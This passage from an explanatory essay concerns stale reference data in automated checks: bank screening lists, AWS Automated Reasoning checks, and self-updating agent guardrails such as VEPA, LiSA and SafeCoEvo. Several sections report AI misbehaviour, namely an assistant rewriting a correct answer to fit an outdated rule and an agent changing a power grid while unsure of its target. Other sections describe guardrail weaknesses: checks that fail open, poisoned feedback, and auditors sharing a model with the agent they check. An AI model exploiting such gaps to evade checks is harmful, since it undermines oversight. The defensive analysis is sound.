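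In 2014 HSBC told Finsbury Park Mosque that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite" and closed its account. Several other banks then refused it as a customer. The mosque later concluded that its World-Check profile was the reason, which is plausible, but the banks do not seem to have confirmed it. If they all relied on that profile, a single wrong entry led to several seemingly independent decisions. The mosque eventually opened an account with a Qatari bank, according to the Islington Tribune's *News agency’s ‘sorry’ over Finsbury Park Mosque ‘terrorism’ allegations*.

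The mosque learned of the profile only in June 2015, from the BBC, and sued for libel the following March. According to Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017), Thomson Reuters admitted that the allegation of continued connections to terrorism was false, apologised, removed it, and agreed to pay damages and legal costs. iMediaEthics' *Thomson Reuters Pays £10K after Linking Mosque to Terrorism* reports damages of £10,000.

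Neither company found its own error. Ramirez learned of the alert the same day because a salesman told him, while the mosque learned of its profile about a year after HSBC's letter, with a journalist's help. Removing Ramirez's alert helped only him, since the matching rule stayed in place for everyone else. Correcting the mosque's profile removed the allegation for every subscriber, but a bank that had already turned the mosque away would still have had to reconsider its decision.

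### Rights to see and correct an entry

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", show people their files on request, and reinvestigate anything people dispute. TransUnion at first believed that its sanctions alerts were exempt because Accuity stored the data. The appeals court in the Cortez case rejected this argument because it would have let any agency escape the law by storing its data with a contractor.

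In its 2021 opinion, the CFPB said that matching by name alone does not meet the accuracy requirement. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The CFPB gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and did not argue that name-only matching is accurate enough. The act has not changed and the Cortez ruling still stands, so an agency that went back to matching by name alone would take a considerable legal risk.

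European law covers more kinds of company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain has its own version. Both let people ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and for any information it has about where the data came from. The organisation normally has a month to reply. It must correct inaccurate data and, where practicable, tell everyone who received the data about the correction. These rights have exceptions, for example where disclosure would make it harder to prevent crime.

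The GDPR also generally requires a company that collects someone's personal data from other sources to tell that person without being asked. But there is an exception if this would take disproportionate effort, and a company with millions of profiles in its database may try to rely on it. People who aren't notified have to guess which company to ask.

Neither law would have given the mosque these rights, because both protect individuals and the mosque's charity is a company. It had to sue for libel, which is slow and expensive. Under American law, a lender that refuses an individual credit because of a credit report must tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied it, so the applicant doesn't have to guess. If HSBC had named World-Check in its 2014 letter, the mosque could have challenged the profile about a year earlier.

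## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks and the documents behind them

Banks and credit agencies take most of their list data from governments or specialist suppliers. A company that uses Automated Reasoning checks, a guardrail from Amazon's cloud business AWS, instead builds its reference table from one of its own documents, such as a staff handbook or a refund policy. Language models translate the document into logical rules, and a program called a solver uses those rules to try to prove or disprove a chatbot's answers.

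A solver accounts for every combination of facts the rules allow, including ones a language model may overlook. An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A park visitor over 65 asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season ticket, and the chatbot says it isn't. The ticket normally costs $35.75 after a senior discount, a processing fee and tax. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the senior discount, but buying $15 worth for $9 still brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination, while two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

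### From a document to a result

The service works in five steps:

1. Somebody uploads the document. Language models go through it in pieces, define variables (such as an employee's months of service) and write rules that connect them. The service merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into what AWS calls a policy.
2. People review the rules, which they can read in structured English or in code. They also write sample questions and answers, state the result they expect for each, and run these as tests.
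3. They save a numbered version of the policy and attach it to a guardrail.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into the policy's variables. They separate the stated facts, such as nine months of service, from the claim, such as "you can take leave".
5. If enough of the translations agree, the solver compares the facts and the claim with the rules and returns a result.

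AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's work as mathematically sound but warns that the translation in step 4 may contain errors.

The guardrail only reports its results. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the company's own application determines whether to show, rewrite or block an answer. Some of AWS's interfaces also require developers to mark the text they want checked. If they forget, the request still succeeds and the answer goes out unchecked. The only sign is a counter in the response that reads zero.

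### The seven possible results

Suppose that a company's handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service. The policy then needs two rules, adapted here from a sample in AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application*:

- Rule 1: if an employee works full-time and has at least 12 months' service, the employee is eligible.
- Rule 2: if an employee works part-time or has less than 12 months' service, the employee is not eligible.

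The solver in effect answers two questions. Can the claim be true if the rules and the stated facts are true? Can it be false? The answers lead to four results:

| Can be true | Can be false | Result | Example of a "yes, you can take leave" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid | To a full-time employee with 14 months' service |
| No | Yes | Invalid | To a full-time employee with three months' service |
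| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable | To someone with 14 months' service who has not mentioned their hours |
| No | No | Impossible | To someone who claims to work both full-time and part-time |

"Impossible" can also mean that the rules contradict each other. The other three results arise when the solver has nothing reliable to work on:

- Translation ambiguous: too few of the language models agreed on what the text meant.
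- Too complex: the text or the logic exceeded the service's limits.
- No translations: some or all of the text did not correspond to any variable in the policy.

If the company introduces leave for carers and nobody adds it to the policy, a question about that leave may produce the last result, "no translations". AWS suggests that an application can show such answers without validation, which means the check fails open.

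A "valid" result can also cover only part of an answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The check might return "valid" for the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

### When 12 months becomes six

Now suppose the company lowers the requirement from 12 months to six and nobody rebuilds the rules. A full-time employee with nine months' service asks whether they qualify for parental leave. The assistant has the new handbook and correctly answers yes.

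1. The language models translate the exchange as full-time, nine months, eligible. They all agree, so the translation gets the highest confidence score.
2. Rule 2 still excludes anyone with less than 12 months' service. The solver returns "invalid" and cites the rule.
3. The application follows AWS's recommended procedure. It sends the rule to the assistant and asks for an answer that is consistent with it.
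4. The assistant now answers, "No, you need 12 months' service."
5. The solver proves this from rule 2 and returns "valid". The employee receives the wrong answer, and the log contains a proof that it is right.

This resembles the dosing assistant that lowered a correct recommendation to satisfy an outdated limit. The assistant might instead notice that the handbook and the rule conflict and keep its answer. The application would then give up after a few attempts and show a warning or a standard message. But rewriting usually makes answers agree with the rules. In An and colleagues' tests, 83% of the answers first judged invalid became valid within five rounds.

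The fault affects only employees with between six and 12 months' service:

| Months of full-time service | Correct answer now | Result for "yes" | Result for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Invalid | Valid |
| 9 | Yes | Invalid | Valid |
| 14 | Yes | Valid | Invalid |

A tester who tried only three and 14 months would find nothing wrong. If the company had raised the requirement from six months to 12, a checker still using the old rules would have certified a "yes" to the employee with nine months, who might then plan a leave that the company refuses.

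### Errors in the extracted rules

Rules can also be wrong from the start, because language models extract them from ordinary prose. In an example from AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests*, the document required at least a year's service for leave, but the extracted rule allowed leave for every full-time employee.

Small differences are harder to see. In a sample from AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, full-time employees with "12+ months" are eligible for leave according to a comment, but the rule underneath requires more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the comment but not under the rule. Tests with nine and 14 months would give the right results despite the mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on a similar guardrail for AI agents, notes that a wrong translation of this kind leaves the solver's verdict unchanged, and cites research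 on detecting such errors.

An and colleagues studied the problem using Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The language models extracted the general rule without its exceptions. A passenger who had been denied boarding was therefore entitled to a refund under one rule but not under another, and the service returned "impossible", which made the mistake easy to find. The policy itself was also unclear. It offers a refund after a five-hour delay but does not specify whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, which only the airline can decide.

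Reviewing the rules took several person-hours and improved the results:

| | Correct answers approved | Other answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
| After review | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. A checker that wrongly approved 15% of bad answers would still have about a one in 20 chance of approving none of 18. The reviewers also used some of the tests while repairing the rules, though they held back about a third.

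Careful review is much harder with longer documents. When An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" without describing a test. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, defines the figure as the share of valid, invalid and satisfiable results that are correct, given an unambiguous translation. The figure therefore excludes every exchange that the language models could not agree on. It also gives little information about errors they share, since a translation can count as unambiguous when all the models make the same mistake. The post does not give the number of tests or explain how AWS decided which results were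 correct.

An and colleagues provide much more detail, but they measure something else and do not present their result as the source of the advertised figure. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of their paper three months after the launch. The main measure is what the researchers call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

They took 563 questions and answers about 59 documents and ran each three times, for 1,689 decisions. An approval means a "valid" result. Two-thirds of the answers deserved one, and the rest were wrong, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to answer from the document. The service wrongly approved 10, so its soundness was 99.4%. Other measures of the same test give a different impression:

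| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong approvals among all decisions | 10 of 1,689 (0.6%) |
| Wrong approvals among answers that deserved none | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Wrong approvals among all approvals | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |

A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved everything would still reach 67%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors cautious checkers. They argue that a company with thousands of conversations a day needs to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval, and that it can revise the unapproved answers or pass them to staff. This is reasonable if the company has enough staff, because the service left 85% of the correct answers unapproved. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on customer-facing policies from six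 businesses, with rules that people had reviewed.

The service approves few answers partly because it requires three language models to agree. Even with a single translation, it approved only 317 of the correct answers (28%), along with 27 that were not correct. Requiring agreement reduced these numbers to 169 and 10.

Approvals would be more reliable for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. At the rates in the test, the guardrail would approve nine of the wrong answers and about 1,420 of the correct ones, so more than 99% of its approvals would be right. This assumes the chatbot's mistakes are as easy to catch as those in the test. The researchers made most of the test mistakes mechanically, by removing conditions or reversing answers, and they note that real mistakes may differ. They also used rules that nobody had reviewed, so a well-reviewed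 policy might do better.

No version of the figure measures whether a document is current. In the test, the rules and the correct answers came from the same documents, so the score would have been the same if every document had been out of date.

### A proof depends on its premises

A "valid" result proves only that the answer is true if the rules and the stated facts are true. In the leave example, the reasoning was correct, but the conclusion was false because rule 2 was no longer true. The solver also accepts the employee's stated nine months as a premise, so a person who miscounts or forgets a break in service can receive a valid proof of a wrong answer.

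*What Can Be Enforced?* states the same limit for guardrails on AI agents in general. It uses "certified" in two senses, neither of which means that an action is safe in every respect. In the first sense, a guardrail can enforce certain rules exactly if it receives correct answers to a fixed set of factual questions. For example, it can stop an assistant from paying anyone more than a daily limit by adding up the payments and checking a trusted clock. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires somebody or something to judge what counts as personal information. It also requires a list of approved recipients, which can go out of date like any other reference table.

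The second sense applies when a fallible judge answers the factual questions. The guardrail can then limit the average rate of missed violations if future violations resemble the examples used to set its threshold. A change of policy can break this assumption, because people labelled the examples under the old rules. A guardrail can also meet the guarantee without being useful, by blocking every action. *LEANGUARD* likewise limits its guarantees to a reviewed policy and trusted inputs.

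Even with these conditions, the proofs are useful because they reduce the question of whether an answer is right to a few smaller questions that people can check, such as whether rule 2 matches the current handbook. A language model asked to judge the whole answer does not provide a list of questions like this.

### Versions, tests and reports

AWS lets users save numbered versions of a policy that cannot be changed afterward, so edits to a draft do not affect the guardrail in use. Older versions remain available for comparison or rollback, according to AWS's reference guide. An application can also record which version approved each answer, which would help the company find everyone who received the wrong advice about leave.

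The fidelity report gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much of the source document the policy covers and one for how accurately the rules represent it. It also links each rule to the statements that support it, so the handbook's author can check the rules without reading formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced these links in February 2026. But the report uses whichever document the company supplies, so if that is the old handbook, the outdated 12-month rule could get a perfect score.

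Saved tests have the same weakness. They work as regression tests after an edit, but in a test written before the change, the expected result for a "yes" at nine months is still "invalid", so the old rules pass. AWS can also generate tests, but it bases them on the document used to build the policy, according to *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).

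In June 2026 AWS added tools that propose repairs to a policy (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). The announcement uses a change from 12 months to six as an example. A person supplies the new document, and the service suggests new rules and shows how they affect every saved test. The service changes nothing until a person accepts the proposal, unlike guardrails that learn new rules from their failures.

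This tool needs a failing test to work from. In the leave example the old tests all pass, so somebody first has to change the expected result for the nine-month case. Otherwise a reviewer following AWS's general advice to reject proposals that make a passing test fail would reject the correct repair.

Fixing a policy can also create a gap that its tests don't catch. In the post's demonstration, a policy wrongly grants leave to a part-time employee. The service deletes the rule that gave leave to anyone employed for six months and adds one that excludes part-time staff. All four tests then pass, but the post doesn't show a new rule that grants leave to full-time staff. If the policy has no other such rule, the guardrail can no longer confirm that a full-time employee is eligible. AWS warns that refinement can make rules diverge from the document and recommends comparing fidelity reports from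 before and after.

Importing a new handbook into an existing policy is riskier. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes an option that merges the new rules with the old ones instead of replacing them. After the change from 12 months to six, the policy would contain one rule under which nine months is enough and another under which it isn't. The check would return "impossible" for every answer about nine months, and AWS's quality report should flag the conflict. But if the company had raised the requirement from six months to 12, and the policy contained only rules that grant leave, the old and new rules would not contradict each other. Employees with nine months would still qualify under the old one.

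### What starts an update

Under AWS's documented procedures, the customer has to start each policy update. Publishing a new handbook on the company's website does not change the policy, because the service built it from an uploaded copy. Automated deployment does not pick up the change either, because it installs the rules it receives without rereading the document. After someone corrects the draft policy, the company still has to save a new version, attach it to the guardrail and make sure the application uses it.

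A company could automate the first step. The fidelity report stores a hash of each document, a checksum calculated from its contents, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyReportSourceDocument*. A nightly program could compare that hash with the current handbook's and alert the policy's owner if they differ. It would raise some false alarms, since correcting a spelling mistake also changes the hash, and it would miss changes that the company announced only by email. It would probably be most reliable to make whoever approves handbook changes responsible for the rules and tests as well.

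### Guardrails that check retrieved documents

Another kind of guardrail compares each answer with passages that a search has just retrieved from the company's documents, so it needs no rebuilding when somebody adds a new handbook. But if the old handbook is still stored, a search for "parental leave" may return either version or both, because their wording is almost the same. If it returns only the old one, the assistant may answer "12 months" and the guardrail will find support for it in the same passage. If it returns both, a guardrail that accepts support from any passage may approve both "yes" and "no" for an employee with nine months' service, while one that rejects any contradiction may block both. Removing the old version, or limiting the search to documents in force on the day, prevents this, but somebody has to record the dates correctly. Checkers that read documents directly can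 also be less strict. In An and colleagues' test, which used one version of each document, one such checker, MiniCheck, approved 84% of the correct answers but also 35% of the others, compared with 15% and 1.8% for Automated Reasoning checks.

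## Guardrails for AI agents that revise their own rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks take their rules from a policy document, and those rules change only when a person starts an update. In 2026 several research groups described AI agent guardrails that revise their own rules, mostly by learning from mistakes they make during use.

Most guardrails do not change after release, while agents gain new tools, companies change their policies and new kinds of attack appear. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed defences therefore become less effective over time. Developers also cannot write down every local norm in advance. For example, an agent may usually pass routine information between colleagues, but not a client's insurance details to a colleague who does not need them.

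### How VEPA stores its rules

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns formal rules. Before an agent acts, a language model converts the proposed action into a record with eight parts: the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The details in each part come from a fixed list of values, which includes "unknown".

A rule in VEPA pairs a condition on this record with a decision to allow or refuse the action. For example, one rule refuses an action if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation. If no rule matches, VEPA abstains, and something else has to decide, such as a language model acting as a judge.

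Two rules conflict if the same action can match both and they give opposite decisions. A regression is a change to the rules that overturns a correct decision, such as the edit that disabled the lead-screening alert at the Brigham.

### Three attempts to repair an email rule

Suppose that VEPA guards a company's email agent with a single rule, which refuses to send confidential data to outside recipients. The agent tries to send a confidential contract to the company's own law firm, with a manager's authorisation. VEPA refuses, and a user reports the mistake. A language model then proposes repairs:

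1. It keeps the old rule and adds one that allows confidential emails if the manager has authorised them. The email to the law firm matches both rules, so a fixed program called the verifier rejects the proposal as a conflict. It returns this email to the model as an example of the problem.
2. It replaces the old rule with two. For confidential emails to outsiders, one rule allows those with authorisation and the other refuses those for which the manager has denied it. These rules can't conflict, but neither covers an earlier email whose authorisation was unknown, which the old rule had correctly refused.
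3. It extends the second rule to refuse emails whose authorisation is either denied or unknown.

| Email | Correct decision | Old rule | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential contract to the law firm, authorised | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Confidential salaries to a journalist, authorisation denied | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Confidential plans to a supplier, authorisation unknown | Refuse | Refuse | Abstain | Refuse |
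| Public brochure to a customer | Allow | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

Unknown values can also wrongly satisfy negative conditions. If a rule allows confidential emails to any recipient who is "not external", it will allow one to a recipient whose employer is unknown. To prevent this, the rule has to exclude such recipients explicitly.

### How VEPA tests a new rule

After each batch of actions, VEPA receives feedback on some of its decisions and updates its rules. The language model can propose adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging rules, and VEPA tries up to 30 proposals per update. The verifier rejects proposals with conflicts or invalid fields. VEPA then replays past actions through the remaining proposals to count the failures each one repairs and the correct decisions it preserves.

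This replay would probably have caught the lead-screening error, but VEPA still allows some regressions. Each proposal gets one score for repairs and one for preserved decisions, and VEPA selects the proposal whose lower score is highest. For example, it would select a proposal with scores of 0.80 and 0.85 over one with 0.95 and 0.70.

A new rule still has no effect until enough past decisions support it. VEPA counts the feedback that confirms or contradicts the rule and estimates how often the rule is wrong. It starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s confirmations and no contradictions:

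probability that the error rate is below 5% = 1 − 0.95^(s + 1)

VEPA activates the rule when this probability reaches 50%, which takes 13 confirmations. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 confirmations, and two raise it to about 51. An active rule loses its authority if it is contradicted too many times.

This standard is lenient, because a rule with 13 confirmations still has an almost 50% chance of being wrong more than one time in 20. Requiring a 95% probability that the rule is wrong no more often than that would take 58 confirmations. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that VEPA could learn from limited feedback. They also acknowledge that the counts are optimistic, because the examples that led the model to write a rule can also count as confirmations of it.

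### VEPA's results

The researchers tested VEPA on three benchmarks with 3,293 recorded agent interactions in total. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed alerts and false alarms. For refusals, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × correct refusals ÷ (2 × correct refusals + wrong refusals + missed refusals)

They calculated the same score for allowed actions and averaged the two. After 30 rounds of feedback, VEPA scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a language model that judged each action without learning. LiSA, another guardrail that learns, scored 0.81. VEPA's score had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the five runs, so its lead over LiSA is uncertain.

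The main comparisons included only actions covered by an active VEPA rule. After ten rounds, VEPA's rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the benchmark. In a separate test that counted every action, VEPA passed the uncovered ones to a language model, and this combination also scored higher than the alternatives.

VEPA had fewer regressions than the other learning methods. Its updates overturned 3.8% of the decisions that every method had originally got right, compared with 8.5% for LiSA. Removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, while removing the requirement for confirmations lowered it by 0.03.

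The fixed guardrail in these tests was a language model without written rules, and VEPA also started with none. The results are good evidence that learning from feedback is better than not learning, but they do not show that VEPA would outperform rules that a company's staff had written and kept up to date.

### LiSA's policies in ordinary language

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that stores its policies as sentences. For example, one policy states that even professionals in confidential roles may share general or public information. At the end of each day, a language model reads the mistakes users reported and writes up to three general policies. LiSA also creates narrower local rules wherever similar cases have different correct answers. The next day, it finds the stored policies closest to each new case and gives them to a smaller language model, which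 decides the case.

LiSA does not replay past decisions before it uses a new policy, and no program can reliably tell whether two of its sentences conflict. Its main safeguard is a confidence threshold, which lets the smaller model see a general policy only if there is a 95% probability that the policy is right more than 55% of the time. This takes about five confirmations without a contradiction, or seven if there is one contradiction. VEPA instead requires a 50% probability that a rule is right more than 95% of the time. LiSA's lower accuracy requirement is easier to defend because its policies are advice that the model can disregard.

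The threshold is weaker in practice than it sounds. When LiSA writes a new policy, it counts every report from that day with the same correct answer as a confirmation, whatever the report is about. If users report seven wrong refusals on seven different subjects, a new policy on one of them could pass the threshold immediately. The local rules have no threshold.

The researchers simulated ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks and five days on a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. On cases not used for learning, the average F1 was 0.818 for the fixed guardrail and 0.962 for LiSA. Without the local rules, LiSA scored 0.931.

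### SafeCoEvo's prompts, memory and permissions

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can update five kinds of stored text after every task: the agent's safety instructions, a memory of lessons, step-by-step procedures, lessons about permissions, and guidance on how to interpret warnings from a separate guard model. Another language model reads the record of the task and the feedback on it, then proposes an edit or leaves everything unchanged.

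In one task, a user asked the agent to deal with power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent didn't know which of three grids served that area, but it chose one and tried to restore its power. SafeCoEvo then stored a lesson not to change critical infrastructure while the target is unclear.

SafeCoEvo checks only the structure of a proposed edit. It does not replay earlier tasks, so a new lesson could cause a regression that goes unnoticed. The researchers tested the guard model more carefully. They retrained it after the first 512 tasks and used a separate set of 200 to choose the best version.

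They then compared the system with a fixed version of itself:

| Tasks | Unsafe outcomes, fixed | Unsafe outcomes, learning | Tasks completed, fixed | Tasks completed, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tasks during learning | 28.4% | 14.0% | 43.8% | 76.1% |
| 200 new tasks with attacks | 20% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
| 100 new general safety tasks | 17% | 23% | 73% | 68% |

The improvement against attacks is very large, partly because the fixed version completed almost none of those tasks. Learning did not help on the new general safety tasks. The increase from 17% to 23% could be chance, since there were only 100 tasks, and a version whose guard had more training returned to 17%. Lessons about attacks seem to have transferred to new situations much better than lessons about other dangers.

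### Learning from mistakes without an outside authority

The three systems learn only from feedback on past decisions. None of them compares its rules with an outside authority, such as the company's current handbook or a regulator's list. In the tests, the feedback came from the benchmarks' correct answers, which never changed, so the results show how well the systems filled gaps in their rules but not how they would handle a rule that had gone out of date.

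VEPA's safeguards could make a stale rule harder to replace. Suppose a company has always let its agent email price lists to distributors, and feedback has confirmed 200 of these decisions. The company then forbids the practice. With VEPA's settings, the old rule would keep allowing the emails until about ten reports contradicted it. A new rule that refused them would start with 200 contradictions from the old decisions, so it would need about 3,800 confirmations to take effect. The replay would also treat the new rule as a regression, even though it is correct, much as AWS's saved tests would. Somebody would have to delete the outdated examples or add a field that separates emails sent before and after the change.

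Unlike systems that learn only from observed failures, the one described in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) learns, without human review, from both its own misses and new attack examples that it regularly collects from outside datasets. The outside examples should help it recognise attacks it has not met, but they cannot show whether a company's policy or a drug's maximum dose has changed.

### Feedback that is wrong, rare or in bad faith

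The learning systems coped fairly well with random errors in feedback. Reversing 10% of the labels given to VEPA lowered its F1 from about 0.86 to 0.81 after ten rounds. Reversing 20% of the labels given to LiSA lowered its F1 from 0.962 to 0.917, or to 0.854 without its confidence threshold. But these errors were independent, so correct reports could outweigh them. If a whole department misunderstands a policy, its reports will all confirm the same mistake.

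Users may also report one kind of error much more than the other. LiSA's simulation reported every mistake, including actions the guardrail wrongly allowed, but hospital staff notice false alarms much more readily than missed alerts. If office workers behave similarly, most reports will be about actions wrongly blocked, and the guardrail will gradually become too permissive. *MemEvoBench* (2026) simulates a related pressure on agents that store their experiences. Its simulated users praise risky shortcuts and criticise safe answers that inconvenience them, which pushes the agents towards unsafe habits.

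Rare feedback slows learning. VEPA still scored 0.79 when only 5% of its decisions received feedback, but an average score is a poor measure of how it handles unusual dangers. If a dangerous drug combination appeared once a month and every case received feedback, VEPA would need 13 months to activate a rule against it, while a regulator's warning could supply the same rule on the first day.

Attackers could try to teach a guardrail the wrong rules. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by corrupting 10% of the feedback labels, all of them on one type of attack. VEPA reached 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative. Corrupted learning material can also cause false alarms. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines attacks that make learned policies too broad, and cites a test of Membrane, another self-updating defence. When 20% of its learning material was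 corrupted, the share of requests Membrane wrongly refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, so a security team that counted only those would have seen little change.

### An AI model as the table's maintainer

The main argument for letting an AI model maintain a guardrail's rules is that people often take too long to update them. SafeCoEvo can store a lesson after a single task, whereas the amiodarone rule at the Brigham contained an old code for more than three years. A model can also read far more rules and reports than a small team could.

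The main objection is that the checker may lose its independence from the AI it checks. In VEPA's main tests, Gemini models both converted the agents' actions into records and wrote the rules. If the agent used a similar model, one misunderstanding could affect the action, its record and the rule. VEPA limits this risk because its verifier and its count of confirmations do not depend on a language model's opinion. However, the verifier checks only that the rules are valid and consistent, and the count is only as reliable as the feedback.

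Yang and colleagues show that an automated maintainer can introduce new faults. Their system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check an agent's actions, and it outperformed four other guardrails on three benchmarks. But when it used two of the models, an average of more than 20% of the programs it first wrote contained security vulnerabilities. An AI auditor then reviewed the programs. With one model, this reduced the share of vulnerable programs for coding tasks from 44.8% to 8.2%.

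Yang and colleagues call the auditor independent, but it runs on the same underlying model as the part that writes the programs. Its separate role and different instructions evidently help, but it may miss the same things as the part it checks. A language model also judged which programs were vulnerable, so the true number of vulnerable programs remaining could be higher. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that an immediate improvement in detection after an update does not show that the examples behind the update were safe to learn from.

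### Models that find errors and models that repair them

Recent evidence suggests that models are better at finding errors in reference material than at rewriting it. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß et al., 2026) tested both tasks on German-language cancer guidelines. In August 2025, two models tried to update a 2021 guideline on a rare lymphoma using the web. When the medical societies published their own revision two months later, the models had predicted only 37% and 40% of its 30 substantive changes.

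The drafts contained serious errors. One model invented 12 studies, and both models presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries. A model maintaining a hospital's drug table could make the same mistake by adding an accurate entry from another country's regulator.

The models were more useful as auditors. The researchers had one model look for errors in 28 recently updated guidelines and the other review its findings. The pair found a faulty formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could have led doctors to classify a high-risk patient as low-risk. They also found a treatment still listed as "off-label" although regulators had since approved that use. Each guideline cost less than $0.50 to process and took a person 10 to 15 minutes to check.

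This is good evidence that models can find errors people have missed, but it doesn't show that they find most of them. Nobody reread all 28 guidelines, so Knauer and colleagues could not estimate how many errors the models overlooked. The two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, date from 2025, and current ones would probably write better drafts.

Other work has found a similar gap between finding errors and repairing them. *LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (2026) reports a talk by the computer scientist Angela Bonifati on inconsistent data in graphs, which store facts as links between items. Repairs suggested by language models often had a valid format but were rarely correct, and Bonifati recommended keeping people involved. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for contradictory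 statements, shows them to visitors through a browser extension, and leaves the repair to people. It can reveal an outdated entry only if another page has the newer fact.

Comparing each entry with its source is more likely to find such errors. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki that a language model writes and maintains. Fixed programs look for structural faults such as broken links, while a language model compares the pages with their source documents and with each other. The system records the causes of errors and adds instructions for avoiding them in new pages. A guardrail's maintainer could compare each rule with the policy it came from in the same way, if somebody supplied the current policy.

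## A worked example of maintaining a guardrail's table

The hospital with the nurses' assistant now has a guardrail table of 2,000 dose limits. The hospital is fictional and all its figures are invented. Its nurses ask the assistant for 1,000 dose recommendations a week, about ten of which exceed the true limit, so a working guardrail raises about ten alerts a week. A pharmacist has just checked the table, and every entry is correct.

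### How quickly the limits go out of date

Suppose that 5% of the limits change each year at random times, which makes 100 changes a year, or about two a week. If nobody updates the table, the share of stale entries after t years is:

stale share = 1 − exp(−0.05 × t)

The term exp(−0.05 × t) is the chance that a limit has not changed at all in t years. After six months the stale share is 2.5%, or about 49 entries. After two years 190 entries are stale, and after five years 442.

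The formula treats changes as a Poisson process, in which a limit is equally likely to change on any day, however long ago it last changed. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) describes this assumption as common in research on how search engines refresh their copies of web pages. The formula uses it by convention, not because of evidence about medicines. A regulator that reviews a family of painkillers may change 30 limits in one day, so a real hospital would see few changes in some months and many in others.

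A count of stale entries also treats a limit that changed yesterday like one that changed last year. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019) points out this weakness in the equivalent measure for web pages. The hospital therefore needs to know the delay as well. If the team compares the whole table with current leaflets at regular intervals, the delay is half an interval on average and a whole one at worst, as with a bank's rescreening. Suppose also that each comparison takes $500 of staff time, and that each stale entry costs $10 a day in harm and delayed treatment:

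| Refresh | Average delay | Longest delay | Stale entries on average | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1 | $30,000 |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 4 | $21,000 |
| Every six months | 3 months | 6 months | 25 | $91,000 |
| Yearly | 6 months | 12 months | 49 | $180,000 |

*An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) proves that, under mild conditions, exactly one interval has the lowest long-run cost. Here it is approximately:

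best interval = √(2 × cost of a refresh ÷ (changes per year × yearly cost of a stale entry))

With these figures, refreshing the table every 19 days costs the least, about $19,000 a year. A monthly refresh would cost only about $2,000 a year more, so the hospital doesn't need to set the interval exactly.

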